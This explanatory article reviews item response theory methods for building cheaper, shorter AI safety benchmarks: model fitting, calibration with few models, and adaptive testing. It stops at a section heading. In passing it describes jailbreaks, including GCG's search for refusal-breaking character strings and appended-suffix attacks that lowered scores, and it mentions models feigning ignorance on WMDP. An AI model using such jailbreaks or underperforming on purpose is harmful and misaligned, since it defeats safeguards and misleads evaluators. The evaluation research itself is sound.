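# Psychometric methods for cheaper AI safety evaluation: short tests, model rankings and safety claims

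## What is a safety benchmark score, and what does it cost to obtain?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring a language model's responses. Researchers use it to test how the model handles harmful, misleading or otherwise risky requests. Each model usually gets a single score, the share of prompts to which it gave the desired response. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores are used in leaderboards, release decisions and marketing.

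Psychometrics is the theory of measurement developed for testing people, from school examinations to personality questionnaires. Its practitioners study how to get a dependable score from fewer questions and how to tell whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Safety evaluators have both problems, because their benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of prompts and nobody can observe a model's safety directly.

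### From one request to one number

SimpleSafetyTests is a set of 100 short, plainly harmful requests. One is for an email that persuades strangers to give the sender their money. That prompt and the rule for scoring responses to it make up one *item*. An evaluator sends the prompt to a model and stores the response. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models. Two of them, Llama 3 70B-Chat and GPT-4 Turbo, wrote the email but included a remark that the request might be unethical.

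A procedure called the *judge* then grades the text. It may be a program that searches for stock refusal phrases, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a second language model with grading instructions. Kaiyom and colleagues averaged the grades of two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) later converted public grades of this kind to 1 for the highest safety grade and 0 for anything lower, so a response that partly complies with a harmful request gets the same 0 as one that fully complies.

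A safety score also depends on the judge's instructions. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) count a request for a keylogger (a program that secretly records keystrokes) as fulfilled even if the model's code does not work, because they want to measure whether the model tries, not how well it programs. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, they require the text itself to appear, so a model that tries but cannot recite it is scored as safe. The largest models score as less safe on these requests, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the smaller ones cannot recite the text.

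The 0s and 1s go into a table with one row per model and one column per item, the *response matrix*. If x_mj stands for the entry of model m on item j, and N for the number of items, the *safety score* of model m is the average of its row:

s_m = (x_m1 + x_m2 + … + x_mN) / N

Llama 3 70B-Chat and GPT-4 Turbo refused every request in SimpleSafetyTests except the one to write the email. In this coding, each model has ninety-nine 1s and one 0, so its safety score is 0.99. The average doesn't show which item a model failed. A model that refused to write the email but explained how to make a bomb would also score 0.99 if it refused everything else.

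Real matrices have missing entries. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran eight benchmarks on 192 models. They obtained complete responses from 169, and the judges returned a usable mark on every item for only 134 of those.

### The benchmarks and their public results

Kaiyom and colleagues cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators of state-of-the-art models had used only 12 as of March 2024. The psychometric studies by Spagliardi and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cover 13 benchmarks between them, and the table lists nine of these. The item counts in the first six rows come from Spagliardi and colleagues. The counts in the last three come from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and exclude unanswered items and items on which every model got the same mark.

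| Benchmark | Content | Response scored 1 | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Direct requests for harmful behaviour, such as cybercrime or misinformation | Refusal | 400 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Adversarial prompts in 314 risk categories, drawn from regulations and company policies | Top safety grade | 5,694 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Prompts from dialogues in which people tried to provoke harmful output | Top safety grade | 1,000 |
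| SimpleSafetyTests | Blunt requests in five areas of severe harm | Top safety grade | 100 |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions in seven safety categories | The safe option | 11,435 |
| WMDP (biology part) | Multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to bioweapons | A wrong answer | 1,273 |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests | Refusal | 438 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless requests that look harmful | A helpful answer | 1,318 |
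| TruthfulQA | Questions that test truthfulness | A truthful answer | 817 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also use three collections of harmful requests: AdvBench (520 items), Do-Not-Answer (802) and AHB (676). They class a further benchmark, Health-ORSC (200), as a test of contextual harm.

A 1 means quite different behavior from row to row. A model that refused everything would score 1.00 on HarmBench and 0.00 on OR-Bench-Hard. On WMDP, a model gets a 1 for not knowing biology or for acting as if it doesn't.

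Much of the data comes from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that Kaiyom and colleagues set up at Stanford University so that outsiders could see the same tests run on all major models. Its first version combined HarmBench, Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafetyTests with BBQ, which tests for social bias, and XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them. Psychometric researchers need every model's result on every item, which HELM publishes, because the leaderboard's averages are of little use to them. A catalogue entry for one of these matrices of results, Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, lists 400 items, 81 models and 32,400 responses. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, in force since June 1, 2026, volunteers keep the leaderboards available but add no new evaluations.

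The same benchmark name can refer to different sets of items. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 510 harmful behaviours for HarmBench, 400 of them text behaviours. Kaiyom and colleagues list 321 prompts under that name, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list 296 after filtering. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AIR-Bench 2024* lists 7,723 items and 66 models for AIR-Bench, while Spagliardi and colleagues have 5,694 items and 82 models.

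The HELM version also presents requests differently, which has a large effect on scores. Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench to compare jailbreaks, which are ways of rewording or padding a request so that a model complies, whereas the HELM version makes each request plainly. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models with the plain requests, then again with a jailbreak that appends a string of seemingly meaningless characters. Scores fell by 25.9% on average with the jailbreak, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 0.913 to 0.625. A safety score therefore depends on the particular prompts, how they are presented and the judge, and so does the score from any short version of the test.

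### Where the cost arises

Filling each cell of the response matrix takes at least one call to a model. Spagliardi and colleagues use six benchmarks with 19,902 items in total, so testing one model takes about 20,000 responses, and their six matrices contain roughly 950,000. They estimate that a full pass over modern benchmark suites takes around 100,000 responses, which assumes either a larger suite than theirs or several models.

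Model calls alone need not be expensive. Spagliardi and colleagues ran 29 models on SafetyBench and WMDP themselves, collecting about 370,000 responses in one day for about $100, or less than $4 per model. Both tests are multiple-choice, so a script can mark the answers. The financial case for asking fewer questions looks weak for tests of this kind, at least at that scale.

Open-ended responses make a benchmark more expensive to run, because a model may write several paragraphs that a judge then has to read. With two language models as judges, as in HELM Safety, 400 HarmBench prompts require 1,200 calls, 400 to generate the responses and 800 to grade them. Some judges also refuse to grade offensive text, so the evaluator has to fill in missing grades. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, returned a usable grade for only 72.8% of one model's HarmBench responses. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized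 Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues) estimates that running a model on a large benchmark can take hours, days or even weeks, and that grading might require hundreds of hours of human annotation or thousands of dollars in fees for a strong language-model judge.

Generating jailbreaks can cost more than either. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG, an automated search for character strings that break a model's refusals, needs 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to produce one test prompt against a small model. Producing one such prompt for each of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours would take about 133 hours of processor time, not including judging the responses.

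A developer may want to repeat this work for the saved intermediate states of a model during training (checkpoints), then for the release candidate and each later version. Testing twenty checkpoints of one model on the six benchmarks above would require about 400,000 responses. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore recommend psychometric methods for benchmarks that evaluators will reuse many times. For a single evaluation, or a benchmark with few items, they think the full test may well be the better choice, because psychometric methods require initial statistical work.

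### Why some items are worth more than others

An item that every model passes adds the same 1/N to every safety score, so it contributes nothing to the differences between models, and deleting it doesn't change their ranking. The same is true of an item that every model fails. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues started with 5,255 items and dropped only 188 because they were unanswered or every model got the same mark, so such uniform items were uncommon in their suite.

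Items on which nearly all models get the same result are the larger source of waste. Seventy-seven models form 2,926 pairs. An item that only one model fails separates 76 of those pairs, while an item that 38 models fail and 39 pass separates 1,482. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models in the data of Spagliardi and colleagues score above 0.95, so most of its items must be similarly lopsided. *Saturation* is the usual term for nearly all models scoring close to the maximum.

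Before safety benchmarks existed, a 2021 study by Rodriguez and colleagues found, according to Spagliardi and colleagues, that fewer than 10% of the items in capability benchmarks determine most of the leaderboard. The figure is now dated, but every short test since has used the same idea of keeping the items that distinguish between models and skipping the rest.

"Worth" here means usefulness for telling models apart, which is only one reason to run a safety test. Kaiyom and colleagues included SimpleSafetyTests as a rough lower bound, a set of requests so obviously harmful that any model should refuse all of them. The item that one model in 77 fails contributes little to a ranking, but that failure may be the most important result for the people responsible for the model.

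### Measuring how well a short test works

Researchers compare a short test with the full benchmark in two ways. *Spearman correlation* concerns the order of the models. One ranks the models by the short test and again by the full benchmark, and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each model. With n models and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ equals 1 when two rankings are identical, is near 0 when they are unrelated, and equals −1 when one reverses the other. It can be high even when every model changes rank. If ten models swap places in neighbouring pairs (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), ρ is still 0.94.

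*Root mean squared error* (RMSE) measures how far short-test estimates are from full scores. It is the square root of the average squared difference between the two across models. An RMSE of 0.02 means that the estimates are typically off by about two percentage points, with large errors counting more than small ones.

Spearman correlation and RMSE can disagree. A short test that overrates every model by 0.05 preserves the ranking perfectly but has an RMSE of 0.05. On a saturated benchmark, where models' scores are very close together, errors of only 0.01 or 0.02 can put the models in the wrong order. Spagliardi and colleagues judge their short tests by Spearman correlation, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prioritize RMSE, so their results are not directly comparable.

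### Reliability and validity

Suppose a man steps on a bathroom scale three times and reads 80 kilograms each time. His measurement has high *reliability* because repeating it gives the same result. If he then concludes that he is in good health, the conclusion does not follow even though the scale works, because body weight is weak evidence of health. Health is the *construct*, the attribute he wants to know about and cannot observe directly. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning that someone gives to a score, in this case his interpretation of 80 kilograms as a sign of good health.

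*Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a coding benchmark that gives nearly the same ranking on every run and passes every internal check. However, its items come from a popular tutorial website, and the top-ranked models are those whose training data included that site. The benchmark therefore measures memorization rather than coding ability, and adding more items of the same sort would only measure memorization more precisely.

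Evaluators can determine whether a short test reproduces the full benchmark largely by calculation, because they can compare its results with those from the full response matrix. They have no such reference for checking whether the full benchmark measures safety. Kaiyom and colleagues say that HELM Safety cannot designate a model as safe, because its tests don't cover all risks or examine each one in depth, and they expect even the best-scoring models to behave unsafely at times. A short test that matched their leaderboard exactly would have the same limits.

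## How does item response theory estimate a model's safety from its responses?

An average safety score counts every refusal equally, whether nearly all models refuse the request or most fulfil it. *Item response theory* (IRT) replaces the average with a statistical model of each response. It assumes that every language model has a hidden trait, and that the chance of the desired response depends on the level of that trait and on the properties of the item. Psychometricians call the trait *ability*, a name from school testing, and write it as θ (theta). On a safety benchmark, ability means the tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards, which is usually a refusal.

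### The two-parameter model

Spagliardi and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both use the two-parameter logistic model (2PL). It gives the probability that a model with ability θ passes an item, meaning that it gets a 1:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

For the SimpleSafetyTests request for an email that persuades strangers to send money, P is the probability that the model refuses to write it. The *difficulty* b is the ability at which models refuse half the time, since θ = b makes the bracket zero and σ(0) is 0.5. A high b means that even models that refuse most other requests tend to write this email. The *discrimination* a sets how steeply the probability of refusal rises with ability around θ = b.

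Suppose the email item has b = 0 and a = 2. A model with θ = 1 then refuses with probability 0.88 and a model with θ = −1 with probability 0.12, so a refusal is good evidence that a model is the more cautious kind. With a = 0.5, the two probabilities would be 0.62 and 0.38, and a refusal would be much weaker evidence.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per item at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model's output nearly the same every time. P is therefore easier to understand as the share of models at a given ability that refuse the request than as the probability that a single model refuses it.

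The *Rasch model*, or one-parameter model, gives all items the same discrimination, so that P = σ(θ − b). Under it, AI models that answer the same items and pass the same number of them get the same ability estimate. Truong and colleagues used it to compare versions of GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, and estimated an ability of 0.99 for the June 2023 version and 0.02 for the November 2023 version. On an item with difficulty 0, the probability of a safe response therefore falls from 0.73 to just over 0.50.

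The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor c, the probability of passing that remains however low the ability:

P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

In an exam, c is the chance of guessing the right option. Open-ended safety items have no options to guess from, but they can still have a floor, because a lenient judge may mark some harmful responses as safe, and small models can pass HarmBench's copyright items just because they are unable to do what is asked. A fourth parameter, d, caps the probability below 1. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, call it feasibility, the highest chance of success that even very able models have on an item.

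### Comparing models that answered different items

Suppose an evaluator gives one model ten easy items, all with b = −1, and it passes eight. Another model gets ten hard items with b = 1 and passes five. Their pass rates are 0.80 and 0.50, but these are not comparable. If a = 1 for every item, the ability that best explains a pass rate p is b + ln(p/(1 − p)). This gives 0.39 for the model with the easy items and 1.00 for the model with the hard ones, which the formula predicts would pass 88% of the easy items. (Ten items each are far too few to be confident of the order, but the calculation is the same for a hundred.)

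This works only if the difficulties of all twenty items are on one scale. An evaluator can put them on one scale by estimating them together from earlier models' responses. Truong and colleagues tested this on 22 datasets, some of them about safety. For each dataset, they left one model out when estimating the difficulties, then scored it on 50 hard and 50 easy subsets of 100 questions each. The range of its IRT estimates included the ability estimated from the whole dataset, whereas averages on the subsets were often far off. I think this is a fair test of the claim, although one model per dataset is a small sample.

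Another of their experiments shows that item difficulties help to predict responses, but not that the ability estimate measures a model better than its average score does. They scored a model on 50 random questions and predicted its responses to 50 others. They judged the predictions by AUC, the probability that a question the model passed has a higher predicted chance of a pass than one it failed. The Rasch model reached 0.78 and the average score 0.50, the level of random guessing. But a model's average score gives the same prediction for every question, so it could hardly have done better than 0.50.

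All such comparisons make two assumptions. The first is that a single trait accounts for the differences between models. If the easy items were about cybercrime and the hard ones about medical misinformation, and models could be strict about one topic and lax about the other, adjusting for difficulty would not make results on the two sets of items comparable. Some IRT models include several traits to handle such cases.

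The other assumption, *local independence*, is that once θ is known, a model's response to one item gives no further information about its response to another. Two near-copies of the same prompt violate this assumption. An evaluator who treats them as separate evidence counts the same evidence twice and becomes too confident in the estimate. Psychometricians check for violations with Yen's Q3, which subtracts the predicted probabilities from the actual responses and measures how strongly the remainders correlate between items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that only about 1% of item pairs exceeded a common warning level of 0.20 on ARC and HellaSwag, two tests of general capability.

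Safety benchmarks may violate local independence more. AIR-Bench, for example, has about 18 prompts per risk category, and these may well resemble each other. Spagliardi and colleagues consider the assumptions of IRT reasonable for their six benchmarks, partly because the fitted IRT model reproduces the share of AI models that pass each item to within 0.04 on average. This is weak support for local independence, because each item has its own difficulty parameter, so the IRT model could match the pass rates of duplicated items just as closely.

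### How much one response contributes

*Fisher information* measures how much the response to one item narrows the estimate of ability. In the 2PL it is

I(θ) = a² · P · (1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when θ = b and the model is equally likely to pass or fail. It shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes more predictable. At θ = b, an item with a = 2 provides 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 units of information, while an item with a = 0.5 provides 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so sixteen of the weaker items provide as much information as one of the stronger. If local independence holds, the information from different items adds up, which is why a short test can work.

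An item with high discrimination is highly informative only about models near its difficulty. For a model three units above b, an item with a = 2 provides 0.010 units of information and one with a = 0.5 provides 0.037, so the less discriminating item is almost four times as informative. For the same reason, the blunt requests in SimpleSafetyTests provide almost no information about most current models, whatever the requests' discrimination.

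### Estimating an ability by hand

Spagliardi and colleagues give the full calculation for finding θ when the item parameters are known. It starts from a *prior*, a statement of which abilities are plausible before the model has answered anything. They use a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate is the value of θ that is most probable given both the prior and the responses. With x for each response (1 or 0), two quantities are needed:

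s(θ) = −θ + sum of a(x − P)

H(θ) = 1 + sum of a²P(1 − P)

The slope s gives the direction of a better estimate, and H is the Fisher information of the items plus 1 for the prior. Newton's method repeatedly replaces θ with θ + s/H until s is practically zero.

Suppose a model responds safely to a single item with a = 2 and b = 0, and the estimate starts at θ = 0. Then P is 0.5, so s = 2 × 0.5 = 1 and H = 1 + 1 = 2, and the first step moves the estimate to 0.5. The table shows how the estimate converges.

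| θ before the step | P | s | H | θ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.038 | 1.786 | 0.521 |
| 0.521 | 0.739 | 0.000 | 1.771 | 0.521 |

The standard error, which describes the typical size of the uncertainty in the estimate, is 1/√H, here 1/√1.771 or about 0.75. Before the response it was 1, the standard deviation of the prior, so one response to a very good item reduced it by a quarter. An unsafe response would have given an estimate of −0.52 with the same standard error. A safe response to an item with a = 0.5 would have given an estimate of only 0.24, with a standard error of 0.97. After 25 items whose difficulties match the model's ability, the standard error is about 0.20 if they all have a = 2 and about 0.62 if they all have a = 0.5.

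The formula for s also shows that the 2PL weights each response by the item's discrimination. Suppose two models answer the same two items, both with b = 0, the first with a = 2 and the second with a = 0.5. One model passes only the first item and the other passes only the second, so both have a safety score of 0.5. The model that passed the first item gets an ability of 0.37, and the other gets −0.37. The Rasch model would give both an ability of 0.

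This weighting is statistically sensible, but it doesn't depend on how harmful each request is. If an item asking for an insult separates the models better than one asking how to make a bomb, refusing the insult raises θ more. θ can therefore be misleading as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

The calculation also treats a and b as known exactly. In practice they are estimates, which are sometimes poor for safety benchmarks, so the true uncertainty about θ is larger than the standard error.

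### Calibration with few models

*Calibration* means estimating item parameters from a response matrix. This is difficult because the models' abilities are also unknown. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use marginal maximum likelihood, which a program can carry out by alternating between two steps. Starting from provisional item parameters, the program works out how plausible each level of ability is for each model. It then adjusts each item's curve to fit those abilities, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing. Computing time is not a serious obstacle. Spagliardi and colleagues used a faster approximate method and ran all their fits and item selection on ordinary processors in one to two hours.

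The small number of models is a much more serious obstacle. The eight benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues contain 5,067 usable items, so the 2PL has 10,134 item parameters, and each item's pair is estimated from at most 192 binary responses, one per model. In the simulations of *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), adding items made the ability estimates more accurate but did little for the estimates of a and b, which improved only with more models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the uncertainty of item parameters falls with the square root of the number of models, so halving it would take four times as many models, or 768 instead of 192.

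Human tests are calibrated on far more respondents than AI evaluations are. According to *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), the Duolingo English Test recalibrates its items every quarter on responses from hundreds of thousands of people. *A Shadow-Test Approach to Adaptive Item Calibration* describes samples of 250 to 1,000 people as low for the 3PL model.

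Of the item parameters, discrimination (*a*) is the hardest to estimate from a small number of models. If every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, and the estimate of *a* grows without limit. This can easily happen by chance in a small group. Özdemir (2026), in *Estimability before accuracy*, simulated tests of 20 items with true discriminations between 1 and 2. With 40 test-takers and complete data, the fitting program produced a usable solution in fewer than half of the runs, and the largest estimated discrimination in those solutions averaged 5.77. With 200 test-takers, the average was still 2.64. Because information depends on *a*², an item with a true value of 2 and an estimate of 5.77 appears to carry about eight times as much information as it really does for models whose ability matches its difficulty.

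The ability estimates in the same simulation were much more accurate, with a correlation with the true values of 0.91 for 40 test-takers and 0.92 for 200. Errors in individual items largely cancel out when a test-taker answers all of them, but not when someone selects the items with the highest estimated discrimination, which favors the items with the largest errors. Poor calibration is therefore a bigger problem for short tests than for IRT scores on a full benchmark.

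Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the size of this problem on safety benchmarks. They randomly split their models into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each half separately, and selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

To fix this, they put priors on the item parameters as well. A log-normal prior on a makes extreme values implausible unless the responses strongly support them, and a normal prior on the item's intercept (the product −ab) does the same for difficulty. With these priors, the 25 items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. This large improvement is a strong argument against fitting a 2PL to a few hundred models without priors. Spagliardi and colleagues also use a log-normal prior on a, but theirs puts 95% of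 its weight between 0.14 and 7.1, which allows values as inflated as those in Özdemir's simulation. In a study of calibration with small samples, König, Spoden and Frey (2022) estimate the spread of a prior from the items themselves.

The retention figures do not quite show that priors find better items, because a prior strict enough to force every discrimination to 1 would give 100% retention without identifying any. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the discriminations unchanged, so they are far from that extreme, but a better test is whether the selected items predict the scores of models left out of calibration. Randomly splitting the models in half makes the figures too pessimistic, because the final calibration uses all of them, but it may also make them too optimistic, because related models can fall in both halves.

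Zhou and colleagues fitted a four-parameter item response model to 41,871 capability items and found that parameters estimated from random subsets of the items correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with those from the full set. But all of these estimates came from the same 12 language models, so the check could not show whether another 12 would give similar values. Twelve responses per item are also very little data for estimating four parameters.

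### Which model suits safety benchmarks?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted models with one to four parameters to each of their eight benchmarks. They compared them by two criteria, AIC and BIC, both of which reward a good fit and charge for every parameter. With k parameters, n language models and a maximum likelihood L (the probability of the observed responses under the fitted model), they are

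AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k · ln n − 2 ln L

and lower values are better. The table counts the benchmarks on which each alternative did better than the 2PL.

| Model | Parameters per item | Better than 2PL by AIC | Better than 2PL by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch (1PL) | b | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 3PL | a, b, c | 1 of 8 (HarmBench) | 0 of 8 |
| 4PL | a, b, c, d | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

AIC and BIC disagree about the Rasch model because they penalize extra parameters differently. Moving from Rasch to the 2PL adds one discrimination parameter per item. Calculated from the published differences, this raises 2 ln L by about 2.6 per item on TruthfulQA, about the same on OR-Bench-Hard, 5.7 on Health-ORSC, and amounts in between on the rest. If all items had the same discrimination, chance alone would raise it by about 1 per item. AIC's penalty is 2 per parameter, so it favors the 2PL on every benchmark.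 BIC's penalty is ln n, or about 5.1 for some 170 models, so it favors the 2PL only on Health-ORSC.

Safety items probably do differ in discrimination, but 170 models seem too few to estimate each item's value well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to the criterion's heavy penalty and keep the 2PL. They point out that the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within every benchmark, but small samples exaggerate this spread, which weakens the evidence. Their likelihood-ratio tests, which reject equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, are more persuasive.

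Truong and colleagues instead chose the Rasch model. With 172 AI models, they found that the 2PL and 3PL predicted held-out responses no better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few AI models. The two results are compatible, because a difference between items can be real but too poorly estimated to improve predictions. The choice makes little difference for ranking AI models that have all answered the full benchmark, as the 2PL abilities estimated by Spagliardi and colleagues correlate at 0.97 or more with plain safety scores. It matters a lot for choosing items, because the Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination.

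HarmBench is the one benchmark where a floor seems to help. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suspect that some of its items are judged leniently. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) also found that a 3PL predicted held-out HarmBench responses better than a single-trait 2PL. On several benchmarks, the 4PL's likelihood came out lower than the 3PL's. The 4PL with d = 1 is the 3PL, so its best fit cannot have a lower likelihood, and the fitting procedure must have failed to find the best solution. The 4PL results therefore reflect the small number of models more than whether safety items have ceilings.

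### What the numbers are relative to

The scale of θ has no natural zero or unit, so researchers must fix it by convention. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving every discrimination. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), a method for grading open-ended responses, makes the usual choice of setting the mean of θ to 0 and its variance to 1. Zero is then the average ability of the models in the calibration, and one unit is their standard deviation.

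Difficulty and discrimination depend on those models too. Suppose the email item has discrimination a = 2 and difficulty b = 0 in one group. An evaluator then recalibrates it on a group whose average ability is one unit higher and whose spread is half as large. The item now has a = 1 and b = −2, so it looks easier and less discriminating, although the prompt and each model's response are unchanged. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore warn against treating these parameters as intrinsic properties of the items.

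An ability of 1.5 in one study is not comparable with 1.5 in another unless someone has linked the two scales. Researchers usually do this with *anchor items*, which appear in both calibrations and should have matching difficulties once the scales are linked. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) links translated benchmarks this way, using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. The Duolingo test links each quarter's calibration to a single reference quarter.

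No value of θ marks the point at which a model becomes safe. A model with a θ of 2 is two standard deviations above the average of the calibrating models, but it would still be expected to fulfil half of the harmful requests with a difficulty of 2.

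## How is a short test chosen?

An item provides much information about a model only if its difficulty is close to the model's ability, which evaluators don't know until they have tested the model. In an *adaptive test*, a program estimates the ability after every response and chooses the next item to match, so different models answer different items. A *fixed subset* has the same items for every model. Its designer uses earlier models' responses to choose items that work reasonably well over a range of abilities. Either method is worth using only if it does better than a *random subset*, which requires no design.

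### The adaptive loop

Psychometricians developed adaptive tests for education, where the method is called computerized adaptive testing. Spagliardi and colleagues use the following loop for safety benchmarks. It needs a bank of already calibrated items.

1. Set θ to 0, the average ability assumed by the prior.
2. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused item at the current θ, and give the model the item with the most.
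3. Let the judge mark the response 1 or 0.
4. Estimate θ again from all the responses so far.
5. Return to step 2, unless the test has reached its budget of items or a target standard error.

Suppose the bank has five items, and item A is the request for an email that persuades strangers to send money. The table shows each item's information at four values of θ, and a dash means the model has already answered that item.

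| Item | a | b | θ = 0 | θ = 0.52 | θ = 0.21 | θ = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – | – |
| C | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| E | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

At θ = 0, item A gives the most information, so it comes first. The model refuses to write the email, and the estimate of θ rises to 0.52. At that estimate, item B's information is 0.56 and item C's is only 0.03. C has the higher discrimination, but it is so difficult that a model at 0.52 will almost certainly fulfil the request. The model therefore gets B. If it refuses again, the estimate rises to 0.86, the standard error drops from 0.75 to 0.70, and D is next. If it fulfils the request, the estimate falls to 0.21, the standard error drops from 0.75 to 0.63, and E is next.

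With a fixed budget, every test is about the same length. With a target standard error, the evaluator aims for the same precision on every model, so some tests will be longer. The standard error is 1/√H, where H is the total information, including 1 from the prior, so a target of 0.3 requires an H of about 11 and a target of 0.1 requires 100. An item with a = 2 adds at most 1 to H, so the first target takes ten or eleven perfectly matched items and the second takes 99.

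The loop is sensitive to grading errors early in the test. If the judge mistook the refusal of item A for compliance, the estimate would be −0.52 instead of 0.52, and the model would get item E instead of B. Later responses can correct the estimate, but some of the test's limited number of items will have been badly matched to the model.

### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this loop to language models during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They used 102 models to calibrate a 2PL for each of six capability benchmarks, then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other models. Early checkpoints of one model received easy HellaSwag items, and later ones received steadily harder items.

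They also ran two simpler methods on random subsets to separate the benefit of the loop from the benefit of scoring models by ability. One scored models by their share of correct answers, and the other ("Random IRT") scored them by θ.

They judged the methods by two main measures, and lower is better on both. For validity, they predicted a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark from its result on another that tests the same capability, such as MMLU and ARC Challenge for knowledge and reasoning, and recorded how many places the prediction was off. For variance, they added up the sizes of a model's score changes between successive checkpoints and divided by its net change over the whole run, so a jagged training curve gets a high value.

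| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 100 items | Variation, 10 items | Variation, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Random IRT | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that IRT scoring raises validity and adaptive selection lowers variance. The results for 100 items support this well. IRT scoring reduces the rank distance by 6.3 places, and adaptive selection reduces it by only another 1.9. For variation, the reductions are 2.0 from IRT scoring and 11.7 from adaptive selection. With ten items, the division is much less clear, because both changes substantially improve both measures.

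"Validity" here means only that one benchmark predicts another. Spagliardi and colleagues did not repeat this test on safety benchmarks, because those benchmarks cover different kinds of harm and there is no single competence they should all measure.

Adaptive selection also keeps out bad items. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 questions that other researchers had marked as having wrong official answers, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive test of the same length. Strong models tend to "fail" a question with a wrong answer key, so its estimated discrimination is low and the adaptive test rarely selects it. A safety item that the judge marks almost at random should rarely be selected for the same reason, although Hofmann and colleagues did not test this.

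In a further experiment, each test ended once the standard error of the ability estimate was smaller than the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. One model needed about 20 HellaSwag items at the start of training and more than 80 midway through, so any single test length would have been too long for some checkpoints or too short for others.

### ATLAS and the target standard error

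ATLAS, the method in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, is for finished models. It can stop at a target standard error, as in the published experiments, or after a fixed number of items. Its 3PL model was calibrated on 3,467 to 4,680 models per benchmark, compared with at most 192 for the safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. After the first item, ATLAS picks at random among the five most informative items, so that the same few don't appear in every test. Each model answers between 30 and 500 items.

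With a target standard error of 0.1, ATLAS used an average of 41 HellaSwag items from a bank of 5,600. The resulting ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. The adaptive test was clearly more accurate than the random one on this benchmark, but its standard error looks too small. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average error would be about 0.08, half of what ATLAS produced. A few models with very large errors may explain part of the difference. The average errors on TruthfulQA and ARC, 0.064 and 0.084, fit the target, while those on WinoGrande and GSM8K are again about 0.15.

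Loosening the target from 0.1 to 0.3 made hardly any difference on HellaSwag. The average test shrank to 30 items, the minimum, and the error rose only to 0.165. The minimum length, rather than the standard error, almost always determined when the tests ended.

### Fixed subsets by clustering

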